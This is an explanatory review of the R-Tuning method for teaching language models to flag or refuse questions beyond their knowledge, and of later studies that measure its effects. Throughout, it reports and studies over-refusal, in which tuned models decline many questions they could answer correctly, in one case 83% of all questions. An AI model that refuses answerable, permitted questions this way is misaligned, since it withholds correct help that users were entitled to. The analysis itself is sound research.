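# R-Tuning's claims on refusal, calibration and honesty, by Hanning Zhang and colleagues, and their reception

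## What R-Tuning does, what its authors claim and how the field received it

R-Tuning, short for Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning, is a method for training a large language model to flag or decline questions it cannot answer correctly. A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes its answers one token at a time. Hanning Zhang, then an undergraduate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), developed the method with eight co-authors. They posted the paper as a preprint in November 2023 and published it in June 2024.

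The method addresses hallucination, which in this literature means a false statement that a model presents as fact. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, looked for the cause in the model's training, which most remedies at the time left unchanged. Some of those remedies gave the model documents to draw on, and others checked its output afterwards.

### The diagnosis

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they train it on a vast quantity of text, and the model stores much of the text's factual content in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Its parametric knowledge is what it can recall from those weights without being given documents. In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model further on questions or instructions paired with the desired responses.

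Zhang and colleagues start from earlier findings that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, while fine-tuning mainly teaches it the form an answer should take. But the people who compile a tuning set do not know which facts a particular model has learned, so some of their questions will ask for facts it lacks. Ordinary, or "vanilla", fine-tuning still trains the model to give the correct answer to those questions, which Zhang and colleagues write "inadvertently teaches it to guess rather than admit its ignorance". If the training data never includes "I don't know" as a response, the model has no chance to learn it.

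In their introduction, the authors present this mismatch as the cause of hallucination. That claim is stronger than their own review of earlier research supports, since the review lists several other causes, including misinformation in the training text, outdated facts, training on human preferences that favours pleasing the user, and randomness in how models choose words. Other groups have found support for the narrower claim that tuning on unfamiliar facts does harm. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on refusal, cites three studies from 2024 in which fine-tuning on examples absent from pre-training raised the risk of hallucination.

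### The procedure

ParaRel, one of the datasets Zhang and colleagues used, includes the question "Which country is Georgi Parvanov a citizen of?", with Bulgaria as the reference answer. R-Tuning begins by putting this question to the model once, before any tuning. The question goes into the certain set if the model answers "Bulgaria" and into the uncertain set if it gives a different answer, such as "Romania". The comparison is loose, since an answer counts as correct if its first few tokens contain the reference answer. For multiple-choice questions, the authors take the option the model rates most probable as its answer.

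The sorting depends on the model. A larger model may correctly answer the question about Parvanov's nationality while a smaller one gets it wrong, so the question would go into a different set for each model.

Zhang and colleagues then build the new training text from the question, the correct answer and a fixed query: "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The text ends with "I am sure" for a question in the certain set and "I am unsure" for one in the uncertain set. The answer in the text is always "Bulgaria", even if the model said "Romania". They call this method padding because they keep the correct answer and add the expression of certainty or uncertainty after it.

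Standard fine-tuning on these texts follows. It adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gives to each token in light of the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model finds the training text probable. The authors count only the answer part towards it, so the model learns to produce the answer and the expression of certainty but not the question. They made a single pass through the data with three base models: OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. All three are small and old by the standards of 2026.

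At test time the model first answers a new question. The tester then adds the fixed query and the words "I am", and the model completes the sentence with "sure" or "unsure". Its confidence in an answer is a weighted average of the confidence of the prediction and the confidence of the "sure" that follows. In this main form of R-Tuning, the model marks its answers but does not withhold any. A refusal happens when whoever runs the system discards the answers marked "unsure".

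Padding also fits the diagnosis imperfectly. If the problem is training a model to state facts that it does not have, R-Tuning still does this for every question in the uncertain set and relies on the added words "I am unsure" to offset the harm.

The variant R-Tuning-R avoids this by replacing the correct answer with a refusal for every question in the uncertain set, using 16 stock phrases such as "It is impossible to know". Questions in the certain set keep their answers, with no expression of certainty added. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model after vanilla fine-tuning answered "Music" when asked what field the physicist Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in, while the R-Tuning-R model replied that it did not know. They still preferred padding for their main experiments. They argued that replacement discards correct answers that could be used for training, and that it is hard to weigh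 precision against recall when a model gives either an answer or a refusal but never both.

A second variant, R-Tuning-U, finds the uncertain questions without using reference answers. It asks the model each training question repeatedly and sorts the questions by how much the answers disagree.

Zhang and colleagues offer two checks on whether the sorting picks out what a model knows. First, they measured the perplexity of the questions in each set, which is high when a model assigns the text a low probability. The certain set had the lower perplexity in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, sometimes by a wide margin. For LLaMA-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that spans 57 subjects, the figures were 22 for the certain set and 116 for the uncertain set. Second, they had a different model, GPT-3.5-turbo, answer the same questions, and its answers varied less on the certain set, again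 in 13 of 15 cases. This suggests that the sets don't just reflect one model's guesses, but also that the sorting partly measures how hard the questions are. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe the uncertain data as "intrinsically more difficult".

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of the procedure. It lets the model label its answers only as sure or unsure, though a numerical confidence score would be more informative. Checking a model's answers is also a less rigorous test of its knowledge than searching the pre-training text for the relevant facts, which they judged would take too many resources.

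### The three claims

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets. In the single-task experiments, they tuned a model on one dataset and tested it on held-out questions, some on the same subjects and some on different ones. In the multi-task experiments, they tuned a model on a mix of five datasets and tested it on those five plus HaluEval, which it had not seen. From the other three datasets, they took only unanswerable questions, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal.

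Zhang and colleagues claim that R-Tuning reduces hallucination because the model declines to answer questions outside its knowledge and does well on those within it. One of their measures is accuracy on "willingly answered" questions, which excludes refused questions and divides the number of correct answers by the number of questions the model chose to answer.

Zhang and colleagues also make a more ambitious claim, that refusal is a "meta-skill" that does not depend on any specific task. They write that a model that learns it on some tasks can apply it to others, and that training on several tasks at once strengthens it. If they are right, a developer could teach refusal with a modest set of questions and expect it to work on subjects the set didn't cover.

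The last claim concerns calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The authors compared R-Tuning with a vanilla fine-tuned model that estimated its uncertainty at test time. That model answered each question ten times, and the share of the most common answer was taken as its confidence. They report that learning uncertainty during training gave better estimates, and they call this surprising because the other method measures uncertainty on the test question itself. The abstract of the preprint, *R-Tuning: Teaching Large Language Models to Refuse Unknown Questions*, mentions only a better ability to estimate uncertainty. The abstract of the published version, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024), *R-Tuning: Instructing Large Language Models to Say 'I Don't Know'*, adds "better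 calibration".

### The authors and the award

Hanning Zhang is the first of the nine authors, but the paper credits Shizhe Diao and Yong Lin with an equal contribution. Diao earned a doctorate at HKUST and joined the chip company NVIDIA in June 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Shizhe Diao* page. On a personal website last updated in December 2025, Zhang lists a bachelor's degree from HKUST (2020–2024), with an exchange at the University of Illinois in 2023, and then a master's course at Illinois under Tong Zhang, the paper's last author. The later work listed there is mostly about reasoning: reward models that score the steps of a mathematical solution, reinforcement learning, and most recently using the proof language Lean for physics. R-Tuning is the only paper on refusal that Zhang selected for the site. The conference's video platform lists a presentation of the work, *R-Tuning* (2024),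 dated 19 June 2024. Zhang's views on refusal are still known mainly from the paper, which presents the views of all nine authors.

The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2024 conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL), in Mexico City. The University of Illinois announced the award on 27 June 2024. Hanning Zhang's website gives the award rate as 6 of 2,434 papers, or 0.25%. The 2,434 matches the number of submissions NAACL used to calculate its acceptance rate. The conference accepted 869 papers, 565 for the main programme and 304 for a secondary volume, Findings, so six awards would be 0.7% of accepted papers. The figure of six is Zhang's own, and it is low by the awards policy of the ACL, the parent association. Under that policy, Outstanding Papers rank below Best Papers and should make up 1.5 to 2.5% of accepted papers, which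 here would mean 13 to 21, though the awards committee has some discretion. The policy also says the awards highlight work that is interesting "in ways that encourage discussion", so the award shows that the reviewers found the paper stimulating, but not that anyone has replicated its results.

### The surveys, and what "honesty" means

In a July 2024 survey, Wen and colleagues single out R-Tuning as a notable example of fine-tuning for refusal, which they call "abstention" and define broadly. A system may abstain because nobody could answer the question, because the model lacks the knowledge, or because an answer would violate human values, as with a dangerous request. R-Tuning mainly concerns the model's lack of knowledge, and "refusal" is used in that sense below. Wen and colleagues also place abstention on a scale from 0 for a plain answer to 1 for a full refusal, with hedged answers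 in between. On that scale, the padded form of R-Tuning, which gives an answer and then "I am unsure", produces partial abstention, and only R-Tuning-R is trained to refuse outright.

They accept that tuning of this kind improves abstention, but warn that it can also make models refuse too much, a criticism that later groups pressed when they used R-Tuning as a baseline for their own methods. They take no position on the meta-skill, noting that researchers disagree about it.

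The other survey, *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), calls a model honest if it has both self-knowledge and self-expression. A model with self-knowledge can tell what it knows from what it does not, and can therefore say "I don't know" or indicate how confident it is. A model with self-expression faithfully puts the knowledge it has into words. The survey cites R-Tuning under self-knowledge, as an example of fine-tuning on a model's internal knowledge so that it can admit ignorance. It also gives a reason to sort questions separately for each model, as R-Tuning does. A model may not retain a fact that appeared in its pre-training text, so it may not know the answer to a question that ought to be easy.

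When researchers count R-Tuning as work on honesty, they mean that the model admits what it does not know. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of honesty, whose opposite is deceit, because a model could reliably admit ignorance and still mislead people about things it knows. The benchmark *BeHonest* (2024) covers awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, avoidance of deceit, and consistency, and R-Tuning addresses only the first. Neither version of the paper's abstract uses the word "honesty", but the university's notice described hopes for models that deal with people in a "more honest and factually accurate way".

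## Hallucination, over-refusal and labels taken from the model's own answers

Zhang and colleagues support the claim of reduced hallucination mainly with accuracy on the questions a model answered. A model that answered one question correctly and refused 999 others would score 100% on that measure. A count over all the questions asked is more informative, and the paper's appendix has the numbers for it for R-Tuning-R, the variant that replaces the answer with a refusal.

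### Counting correct, wrong and refused answers

LLaMA-7B was tested on ParaRel questions about subjects absent from its tuning data. After R-Tuning-R, it answered 28.07% of them and got 69.54% of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 20 correct answers (0.2807 × 69.54 = 19.5), 9 wrong answers and 72 refusals. After vanilla fine-tuning, it answered all 100, getting 43 right and 57 wrong. R-Tuning-R therefore produced about 48 fewer wrong answers and 24 fewer correct ones.

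The claim holds on this count. Answering less often doesn't fully explain the drop, since a vanilla model that refused 72 questions at random would still have given about 12 correct answers and 16 wrong ones.

The same appendix allows an estimate of over-refusal, meaning the refusal of questions the model could have answered correctly. Before tuning, LLaMA-7B answered 34 of every 100 of these questions correctly. R-Tuning-R answered only 28 of every 100, and the untuned model had been right on 63% of those, or about 18. R-Tuning-R therefore refused the other 16 or 17, almost half of the questions the original model could answer. On subjects that did appear in the tuning data, it refused only about 6 of the 38 that the original model could answer.

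An extreme case is OpenLLaMA-3B on unfamiliar MMLU subjects, where R-Tuning-R answered only 2.41% of the questions. Its accuracy on those was 24.55%, about chance for four options. Refusing almost every question is defensible for a model that does no better than chance, but it did no better on the few it answered. For the larger LLaMA-13B on the same subjects, compared with vanilla fine-tuning, wrong answers fell from 49 to 16 per 100 questions, but correct answers also fell, from 51 to 33.

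Zhang and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost answers with a different training objective, "min-loss", which scores the model on either the correct answer or the refusal, whichever has the lower loss. For LLaMA-7B on the unfamiliar ParaRel subjects, this raised the answer rate from 28% to 49%, adding 8 correct answers and 13 wrong ones per 100 questions. They concluded that because a model's knowledge is limited, no fine-tuning method can achieve both high accuracy and a high answer rate. Limited knowledge explains why a model must refuse some questions, but not why it refuses questions it could answer.

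### How the labels can mislead

One possible explanation is the way the training questions are labeled. R-Tuning sorts each question into a certain or an uncertain set based on a single attempt, which cannot show how reliably the model answers it. A question that the model would get right six times in ten is therefore treated as either fully certain or fully uncertain.

On multiple-choice questions, the certain set also includes lucky guesses. The untuned LLaMA-13B got 41% of MMLU test questions right in the subjects used for tuning. If it knew a share k of the answers and guessed evenly among four options on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.41, so k is about 0.2 and nearly half the questions in its certain set would be lucky guesses. For LLaMA-7B, which got 27% right, the proportion would be about nine in ten. Real models do not guess evenly, and the perplexity gap that Zhang and colleagues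 found between the certain and uncertain sets suggests that the sorting captured something besides luck. Still, some of the questions marked "I am sure" must be ones the model did not know.

The labels also go out of date, because the questions are sorted before tuning and tuning changes what a model can answer. On ParaRel test questions from the tuned subjects, LLaMA-7B answered 38% correctly before tuning and 64% after vanilla fine-tuning, so training made many missed questions answerable. R-Tuning-R still trains the model to refuse questions it missed before tuning. The resulting model answered 38% of the same test questions correctly, no more than the untuned model.

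R-Tuning-U, which sorts by disagreement among ten answers, has different faults. Its measure of uncertainty is the entropy

u = −Σ p(aⱼ) ln p(aⱼ),

where p(aⱼ) is the share of the ten answers that gave answer aⱼ. If a model replies "Romania" all ten times to the question about Georgi Parvanov, u is zero and the question counts as certain. The training text then pairs the correct answer, "Bulgaria", with "I am sure", and the model learns to be sure of an answer it never gave.

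R-Tuning-U also marks exactly half the questions "unsure", regardless of how many the model can answer. If a model could answer 90 out of 100 questions, it would be trained to express doubt about at least 40 of its correct answers. R-Tuning-U still beat the standard version in 8 of 12 comparisons on average precision, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A badly placed cut-off can leave that ranking intact, but it does more damage when the model has to refuse every question on one side of it.

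### Conflicting labels and attempts to repair them

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, traced over-refusal to two kinds of conflict in the training data. In a static conflict, two questions with nearly identical internal representations in the model carry opposite labels, one an answer and the other "I don't know". They compared each refusal example with the known questions and found many pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. A model trained to answer one question in such a pair and refuse the other may end up refusing both.

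A dynamic conflict arises when the model becomes able to answer a question during tuning but the question's label is still a refusal. To look for this, Zhu and colleagues briefly tuned Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered well, then retested it on the rest. On MMLU, its performance improved on 69% of the questions where its correctness score had been below 0.5. That figure includes even tiny rises in the probability of the right option, so the model may still not have known the answers to many of those questions. On TriviaQA, which has free-text answers, the share was 12 to 23%, depending on how many questions they used for tuning.

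Their version of R-Tuning nevertheless did badly on TriviaQA. Before tuning, Llama-3-8B answered 66.8% of questions correctly and 33.2% wrongly. After tuning, it answered 45.4% correctly and 13.2% wrongly, and refused the remaining 41.4%, so correct answers fell slightly more than wrong ones. The results were far better on MMLU, where correct answers fell by 3 percentage points and wrong ones by nearly 12.

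Their remedy, CRaFT, filters the training data. It discards a refusal example if the model's correctness on that question did not fall in the trial tuning. From what remains, it keeps the known questions on which the model is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain. On TriviaQA this raised their own measure, the Truthful Helpfulness Score, from 18.8 to 21.5. They define the score geometrically, but it reduces to

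THS = C − W × (C₀ / W₀),

where C and W are the percentages of correct and wrong answers after tuning, and C₀ and W₀ the percentages before it. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA the ratio C₀/W₀ is about 2, so avoiding one wrong answer makes up for losing two correct ones.

That weighting matters because CRaFT produced fewer correct answers (43.5%) as well as fewer wrong ones (10.9%). If each wrong answer cancels only one correct answer, the untuned model scores 33.6, the R-Tuning version 32.2 and CRaFT 32.6. CRaFT gave fewer correct answers than the R-Tuning version in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. It often improved the trade-off between wrong and correct answers, but it seldom recovered the correct answers lost to over-refusal.

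Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier evidence of over-refusal from *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, by Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), published at the machine-learning conference ICML. Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy fell after tuning from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. However, only the figures after tuning are accuracies. The starting figures are the shares of questions that Llama-2-7B-chat answered correctly ten times out of ten, which was Cheng and colleagues' test for whether a model knew something. The model's ordinary accuracy would have been higher (Zhu and colleagues measured 54.0% on TriviaQA), so the comparison probably understates the loss.

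Cheng and colleagues' results give a more direct measure of over-refusal. They trained the model to refuse every question it had not answered correctly ten times out of ten. The questions it knew by this standard but still refused made up 19.24% of the TriviaQA test set, or 43% of the questions it knew. They reduced the problem with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. For a known question, the correct answer was the better response and the refusal was the worse one. Correct answers rose from 28.57% to 39.30%, but the model also refused fewer of the questions it did not know.

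Their experiments also support taking the labels from the model being tuned, a central choice in R-Tuning. When they tuned Llama-2 on labels from Mistral-7B instead of its own, the known questions it refused rose from 19% to 28% of the test set. Mistral-7B's labels contained more refusals, which may account for part of the rise.

Runchuan Zhu, who led the CRaFT paper, also led a further attempt to reduce over-refusal. In *GRAIT*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used gradients, which measure how a training example would change the model's weights, to choose and weight examples. They selected those that best taught refusal and gave less weight to any that would also push the model to refuse known questions. An example's effects on refusal and on over-refusal had a correlation of 0.886, and the team concluded that over-refusal can be reduced but not eliminated.

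As a baseline in the GRAIT experiments, R-Tuning left Llama-3-8B answering 56.6% of TriviaQA questions correctly and 28.3% wrongly, compared with 45.4% and 13.2% in the CRaFT experiments. Both used the same model, number of training questions and ratio of answers to refusals. The main reported difference is that the GRAIT experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while the CRaFT experiments adjusted all the weights for this task. The amount of over-refusal therefore depends heavily on the tuning method as well as the labels.

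### Rewards in place of fixed labels

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the labels with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training favours those with higher rewards. The reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average reward for answering is 2p − 1, so refusing gives a higher average reward when p is below one half.

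The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. In a group of one refusal and one wrong answer, the refusal scores above the average. If the group also contains several correct answers, the average rises above zero and the refusal scores below it. The incentive to refuse therefore changes as the model improves, without anyone sorting the questions beforehand. In their experiments, a two-valued reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for both refusals and errors drove refusals almost to zero.

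Wei and colleagues trained the models on one set of questions, CRAG, and tested them on four. They ran the tests with and without retrieval, which supplies the model with documents to draw on. The average results for Qwen2.5-7B, as percentages of all questions, were:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct, no retrieval | Wrong, no retrieval | Correct, with retrieval | Wrong, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
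| Untuned | 22.7 | 61.4 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
| R-Tuning baseline | 9.8 | 11.3 | 37.7 | 35.6 |
| TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 37.6 | 14.6 |

Without retrieval, the R-Tuning baseline removed four-fifths of the wrong answers and more than half of the correct ones. With retrieval, it lost almost no correct answers, but wrong answers also fell much less, by only 11 points. TruthRL kept almost twice as many correct answers as the baseline without retrieval, at nearly the same error rate. With retrieval, it matched the baseline on correct answers and made fewer than half as many errors. TruthRL's reward trains for its headline score, correct answers minus wrong ones, so that score favours it over methods with other objectives, but the separate counts of correct and wrong answers also show a clear advantage.

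In one experiment, Wei and colleagues drew up a fixed list of questions beyond the model's knowledge before training, then rewarded the model for refusing to answer them. Adding these rewards lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the list becoming outdated as the model changed.

Training with rewards can still cause over-refusal, however. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on Natural Questions in *KARL*. R-Tuning cut Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from 55.3% to 18.4% and its correct ones from 38.7% to 24.8%. TruthRL's reward did better, with 11.5% wrong and 34.9% correct. On Qwen2.5-7B, though, it cut correct answers from 23.0% to 11.9%, and the model refused 83% of the questions. Gao and colleagues explain that early in training, groups of responses with wrong answers and refusals but no correct answer are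 common. Refusals earn the highest reward in these groups, so the model can learn to refuse everything. Their own method rewards a refusal only if no response in the group is correct, and it begins with a stage that puts more weight on finding correct answers. With it, Llama-3.1-8B gave 42.7% correct and 16.7% wrong answers.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, by Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), applied R-Tuning to the small model Granite-3.3-2B and then continued with reinforcement learning. The resulting model answered 21% of mathematics problems correctly and 34% wrongly. A model first trained to refuse a random 30% of its training questions did better, with 35% correct and 26% wrong. Since the random refusals were unrelated to what the model knew, Jha and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the models learned to refuse. After R-Tuning the model said "I don't know" about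 60% of the time, and reinforcement learning could not make up for this. The test had only about 100 questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Which version the critics tested

In all these comparisons, "R-Tuning" means training a model to say "I don't know" in place of an answer. Zhang and colleagues did this only in R-Tuning-R. Their main version keeps the answer and only marks it, so a user can still read one marked "unsure". The sorting rules differ too:

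| Version | Attempts per question | Question counts as unknown if | Training response for unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main version | 1 | the answer is wrong | correct answer, then "I am unsure" |
| Zhang and colleagues, R-Tuning-R | 1 | the answer is wrong | one of 16 refusal phrases |
| Cheng and colleagues | 10 | any answer is wrong | a fixed refusal sentence |
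| Zhu and colleagues, baseline for CRaFT | 10 on free-text questions | the share of correct answers is below a threshold | "I don't know" |
| Wei and colleagues, baseline for TruthRL | 256 | every answer is wrong | "I don't know" |

Some of these choices make over-refusal more likely than the original procedure would. In the CRaFT experiments, the training data contained four refusals for every answer. Llama-3-8B could already answer two-thirds of the TriviaQA test questions, so R-Tuning's own sorting would have produced a much smaller share of refusals. The TruthRL baseline makes over-refusal less likely, because it treats a question as unknown only after 256 failed attempts rather than after one. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5-7B still lost more than half its correct answers.

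The defence is therefore sound but limited. The critics' figures describe the replacement variant, R-Tuning-R, and the original paper's counts for that variant show the same kind of loss. The main version avoids the loss only if someone uses the answers marked "unsure". Those marks come from the same one-attempt sorting, so an operator who discards every "unsure" answer may discard correct ones too. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many, because their answer rates for ParaRel and MMLU cover R-Tuning-R and min-loss training but not the main version.

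## Whether refusal carries over to unseen subjects and tasks

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a meta-skill, claiming that it is independent of the task and that tuning on more tasks strengthens it. Testing the first claim requires giving the model a task absent from its tuning data, with some questions it can answer and some it can't. The model should refuse the ones it can't answer and still answer the rest. Testing the second requires tuning models on different numbers of tasks, keeping the total number of training questions constant, and comparing the models on a task that none of them has seen.

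### Average precision

Most of the paper's evidence on this point is in the form of average precision (AP), the score for how well confidence ranks answers. The tester sorts the answers from most to least confident and works down the list:

AP = Σ [R(k) − R(k−1)] × P(k),

where P(k) is the share of the k most confident answers that are correct, and R(k) is the share of all the correct answers that appear among those k.

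Suppose a model answers four questions and gets two right. If the correct answers rank first and second, precision is 1 at both positions and AP is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.0. If they rank first and fourth, precision is 1 at the first position but 2/4 at the fourth, so AP is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75.

A model that marked all four answers "unsure" would still have an average precision (AP) of 1.0 if it gave the correct answers higher confidence than the incorrect ones. AP also depends on accuracy. If confidence is random, AP is close to the share of questions answered correctly, so a model can score higher just by getting more of them right.

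### Unseen subjects

In the single-task experiments, Zhang and colleagues tuned models on questions from 15 of ParaRel's 31 subject domains and held out the other 16. They split MMLU's subjects in half the same way.

On the held-out subjects, R-Tuning had a higher AP (here on a scale of 0 to 100) than vanilla fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. The gains were large for LLaMA-13B (77.30 against 64.12 on ParaRel and 77.41 against 67.38 on MMLU) but only 1 to 2 points in the other two cases. R-Tuning scored lower with LLaMA-7B on ParaRel (74.61 against 78.08) and with OpenLLaMA-3B on MMLU, where both methods scored near chance. On subjects that were in the tuning data, it scored higher in all six comparisons.

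Part of the large ParaRel gain comes from a weak baseline. Vanilla LLaMA-13B scored 14 points lower than vanilla LLaMA-7B on the same questions, while R-Tuning improved by less than 3 points with the larger model. The paper gives no margins of error, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

These experiments test transfer between subjects but not between tasks, because the form of the question stays the same. The held-out half of MMLU was also slightly easier, and all three models did better on it before any tuning.

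### Unseen tasks

Of the five datasets in the multi-task mix, ParaRel and MMLU test recall, WiCE and FEVER ask whether a passage supports a claim, and HotpotQA asks questions about documents supplied with them. The unseen dataset was the question-answering part of HaluEval. R-Tuning's lead over vanilla fine-tuning, in AP points, was:

| Test set | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
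| ParaRel | +0.17 | −0.46 | +5.02 |
| MMLU | −0.01 | −9.69 | −1.14 |
| WiCE | −4.31 | −10.45 | +3.95 |
| HotpotQA | +9.64 | +15.65 | +13.23 |
| FEVER | +8.84 | +5.06 | +0.24 |
| HaluEval-QA (unseen) | +1.74 | +0.95 | +4.63 |

Zhang and colleagues write that R-Tuning "consistently outperforms all baseline models" on this measure. That is true of the averages they report and of the unseen dataset, but on the five tuned datasets R-Tuning won only 9 of 15 comparisons. Much of its lead in the averages comes from HotpotQA. On the other four tuned datasets, vanilla LLaMA-7B is ahead by an average of almost 4 points.

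The only evidence for transfer to a new task is therefore gains of 1.7, 1.0 and 4.6 points on one dataset, HaluEval. HaluEval is also similar to the tuning data. Each question comes with a passage that bears on the answer, as in about three-quarters of the tuning data, so the test measures reading as well as recall. HaluEval's creators took these questions from HotpotQA, one of the five datasets used for tuning. Typical questions in both ask for a comparison, such as which of two magazines started first (HotpotQA) or which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles (HaluEval). Even so, R-Tuning's lead was much smaller on HaluEval than on HotpotQA.

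None of the runs isolates the effect of adding tasks, because Zhang and colleagues did not vary the number of datasets in the mix or test the single-task models on HaluEval. The closest available comparison is between R-Tuning's single-task and multi-task scores on MMLU. After single-task tuning, LLaMA-7B scored 59.05 on the tuned subjects and 68.69 on the held-out ones, but it scored 54.19 after multi-task tuning. LLaMA-13B's multi-task score fell between its two single-task scores. The mixed training set was also several times larger, so even a clear improvement could have come from the extra questions.

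Varied training data plausibly helps, and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of models that read text in images, offers some indirect support. The study trained small classifiers, or probes, to judge from a model's internal state whether it should abstain. On datasets other than the one used for training, the best probe made the right decision 63.6% of the time on average, which was worse than checking whether the model's repeated answers agreed. When the probe was trained on the most varied dataset, the figure rose to 67.5%, slightly better than the agreement check. But a probe leaves the model unchanged, so this is weak evidence about fine-tuning.

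### Questions that have no answer

Zhang and colleagues also tested refusal directly, on 5,475 unanswerable questions from three datasets. The questions in FalseQA have false premises, such as that mice can catch cats. Those in NEC are about invented things, and the rest are the unanswerable questions in SelfAware. R-Tuning models refused 87% to 99% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset. Vanilla models refused 1% to 35% and untuned models 2% to 28%, although their prompts allowed them to refuse.

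These differences are large, and R-Tuning's training data contained no questions of this kind. But a model that refused everything would score 100%. Zhang and colleagues left out SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions, which would have shown whether the models were refusing because they lacked the answer or just because a question looked unfamiliar. The second explanation is a real possibility, given how many ordinary questions R-Tuning-R refused on unfamiliar ParaRel subjects.

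Later researchers have also used tests that include answerable questions as a control. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses UnknownBench, which matches the unanswerable questions in FalseQA and NEC with an equal number of answerable ones. Results on another benchmark, *DeclineCraft* (2026), suggest how much the answerable questions can matter. Trust-Align 3B, a model tuned to abstain by a different method, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the questions it should not have answered, up from 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

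### Later tests on unseen datasets

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, came closer to the test that the first claim needs. They tuned models on ParaRel alone and tested them on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They used R-Tuning's main version and counted an answer marked "unsure" as a refusal. Their reliability score is the harmonic mean of two others, one for still answering the questions the original model got right and one for refusing those it got wrong. A low score on either pulls it down. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

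| Llama-3-8B | ParaRel (tuned) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Reliability: better of two prompts, no tuning | 69.3 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| Reliability: An and Xu's method | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Correct answers (%): untuned | 48.8 | 68.4 | 37.1 | 65.3 |
| Correct answers (%): R-Tuning | 40.5 | 26.3 | 10.8 | 14.6 |

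R-Tuning was the most reliable of these methods on the dataset used for tuning and the least reliable on the other three, where prompting the untuned model with examples of refusals or of stated confidence worked better. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-7B, with R-Tuning's reliability falling from 82.7 on ParaRel to between 38.7 and 54.4 on the other datasets.

The Llama model still refused questions on a new dataset, TriviaQA, but it lost much of its ability to choose which ones to refuse. Its refusal rates can be roughly estimated from the scores. On ParaRel, it marked as "unsure" about three-quarters of the questions it had got wrong before tuning and at most about a quarter of those it had got right. On TriviaQA, it again marked about three-quarters of the questions it had got wrong, but also at least half of those it had got right.

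An and Xu's own method also trained only on ParaRel but did much better on other datasets. It has the model answer each question ten times and groups the answers by meaning. It then rewards the model for correct answers, and for saying "sure" only when at least half of the ten answers agree. So refusal learned on one dataset can work on others. This supports the idea of refusal as a meta-skill, but not R-Tuning as a way of teaching it.

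The experiments by Wei and colleagues are kinder to R-Tuning. Three of their four test sets were absent from the tuning data, including MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps. For Llama-3.1-8B without retrieved documents, as percentages of all questions:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct, vanilla | Wrong, vanilla | Correct, R-Tuning | Wrong, R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (tuned) | 28.9 | 71.1 | 25.8 | 39.5 |
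| Natural Questions | 30.8 | 69.2 | 25.9 | 42.5 |
| HotpotQA | 30.5 | 69.5 | 23.2 | 26.7 |
| MuSiQue | 9.1 | 90.9 | 4.5 | 25.2 |

On the unseen datasets, R-Tuning gave 27 to 66 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than vanilla fine-tuning, and 5 to 7 fewer correct ones. Refusal clearly transferred by this comparison, which is the one Zhang and colleagues chose. The result is less impressive next to the untuned model, which answered 43.9% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset correctly and 49.2% incorrectly. R-Tuning gave 7 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than that model, but also 18 fewer correct ones.

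The training data may explain some of the difference between the two studies. ParaRel consists of short questions built from a few dozen relations, such as a person's citizenship or field of work. Wei and colleagues trained on a broader set and were stricter about which questions counted as unknown. Both studies cover only factual question answering, so neither shows whether refusal would transfer to a very different task, such as writing code.

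### When the prompt changes

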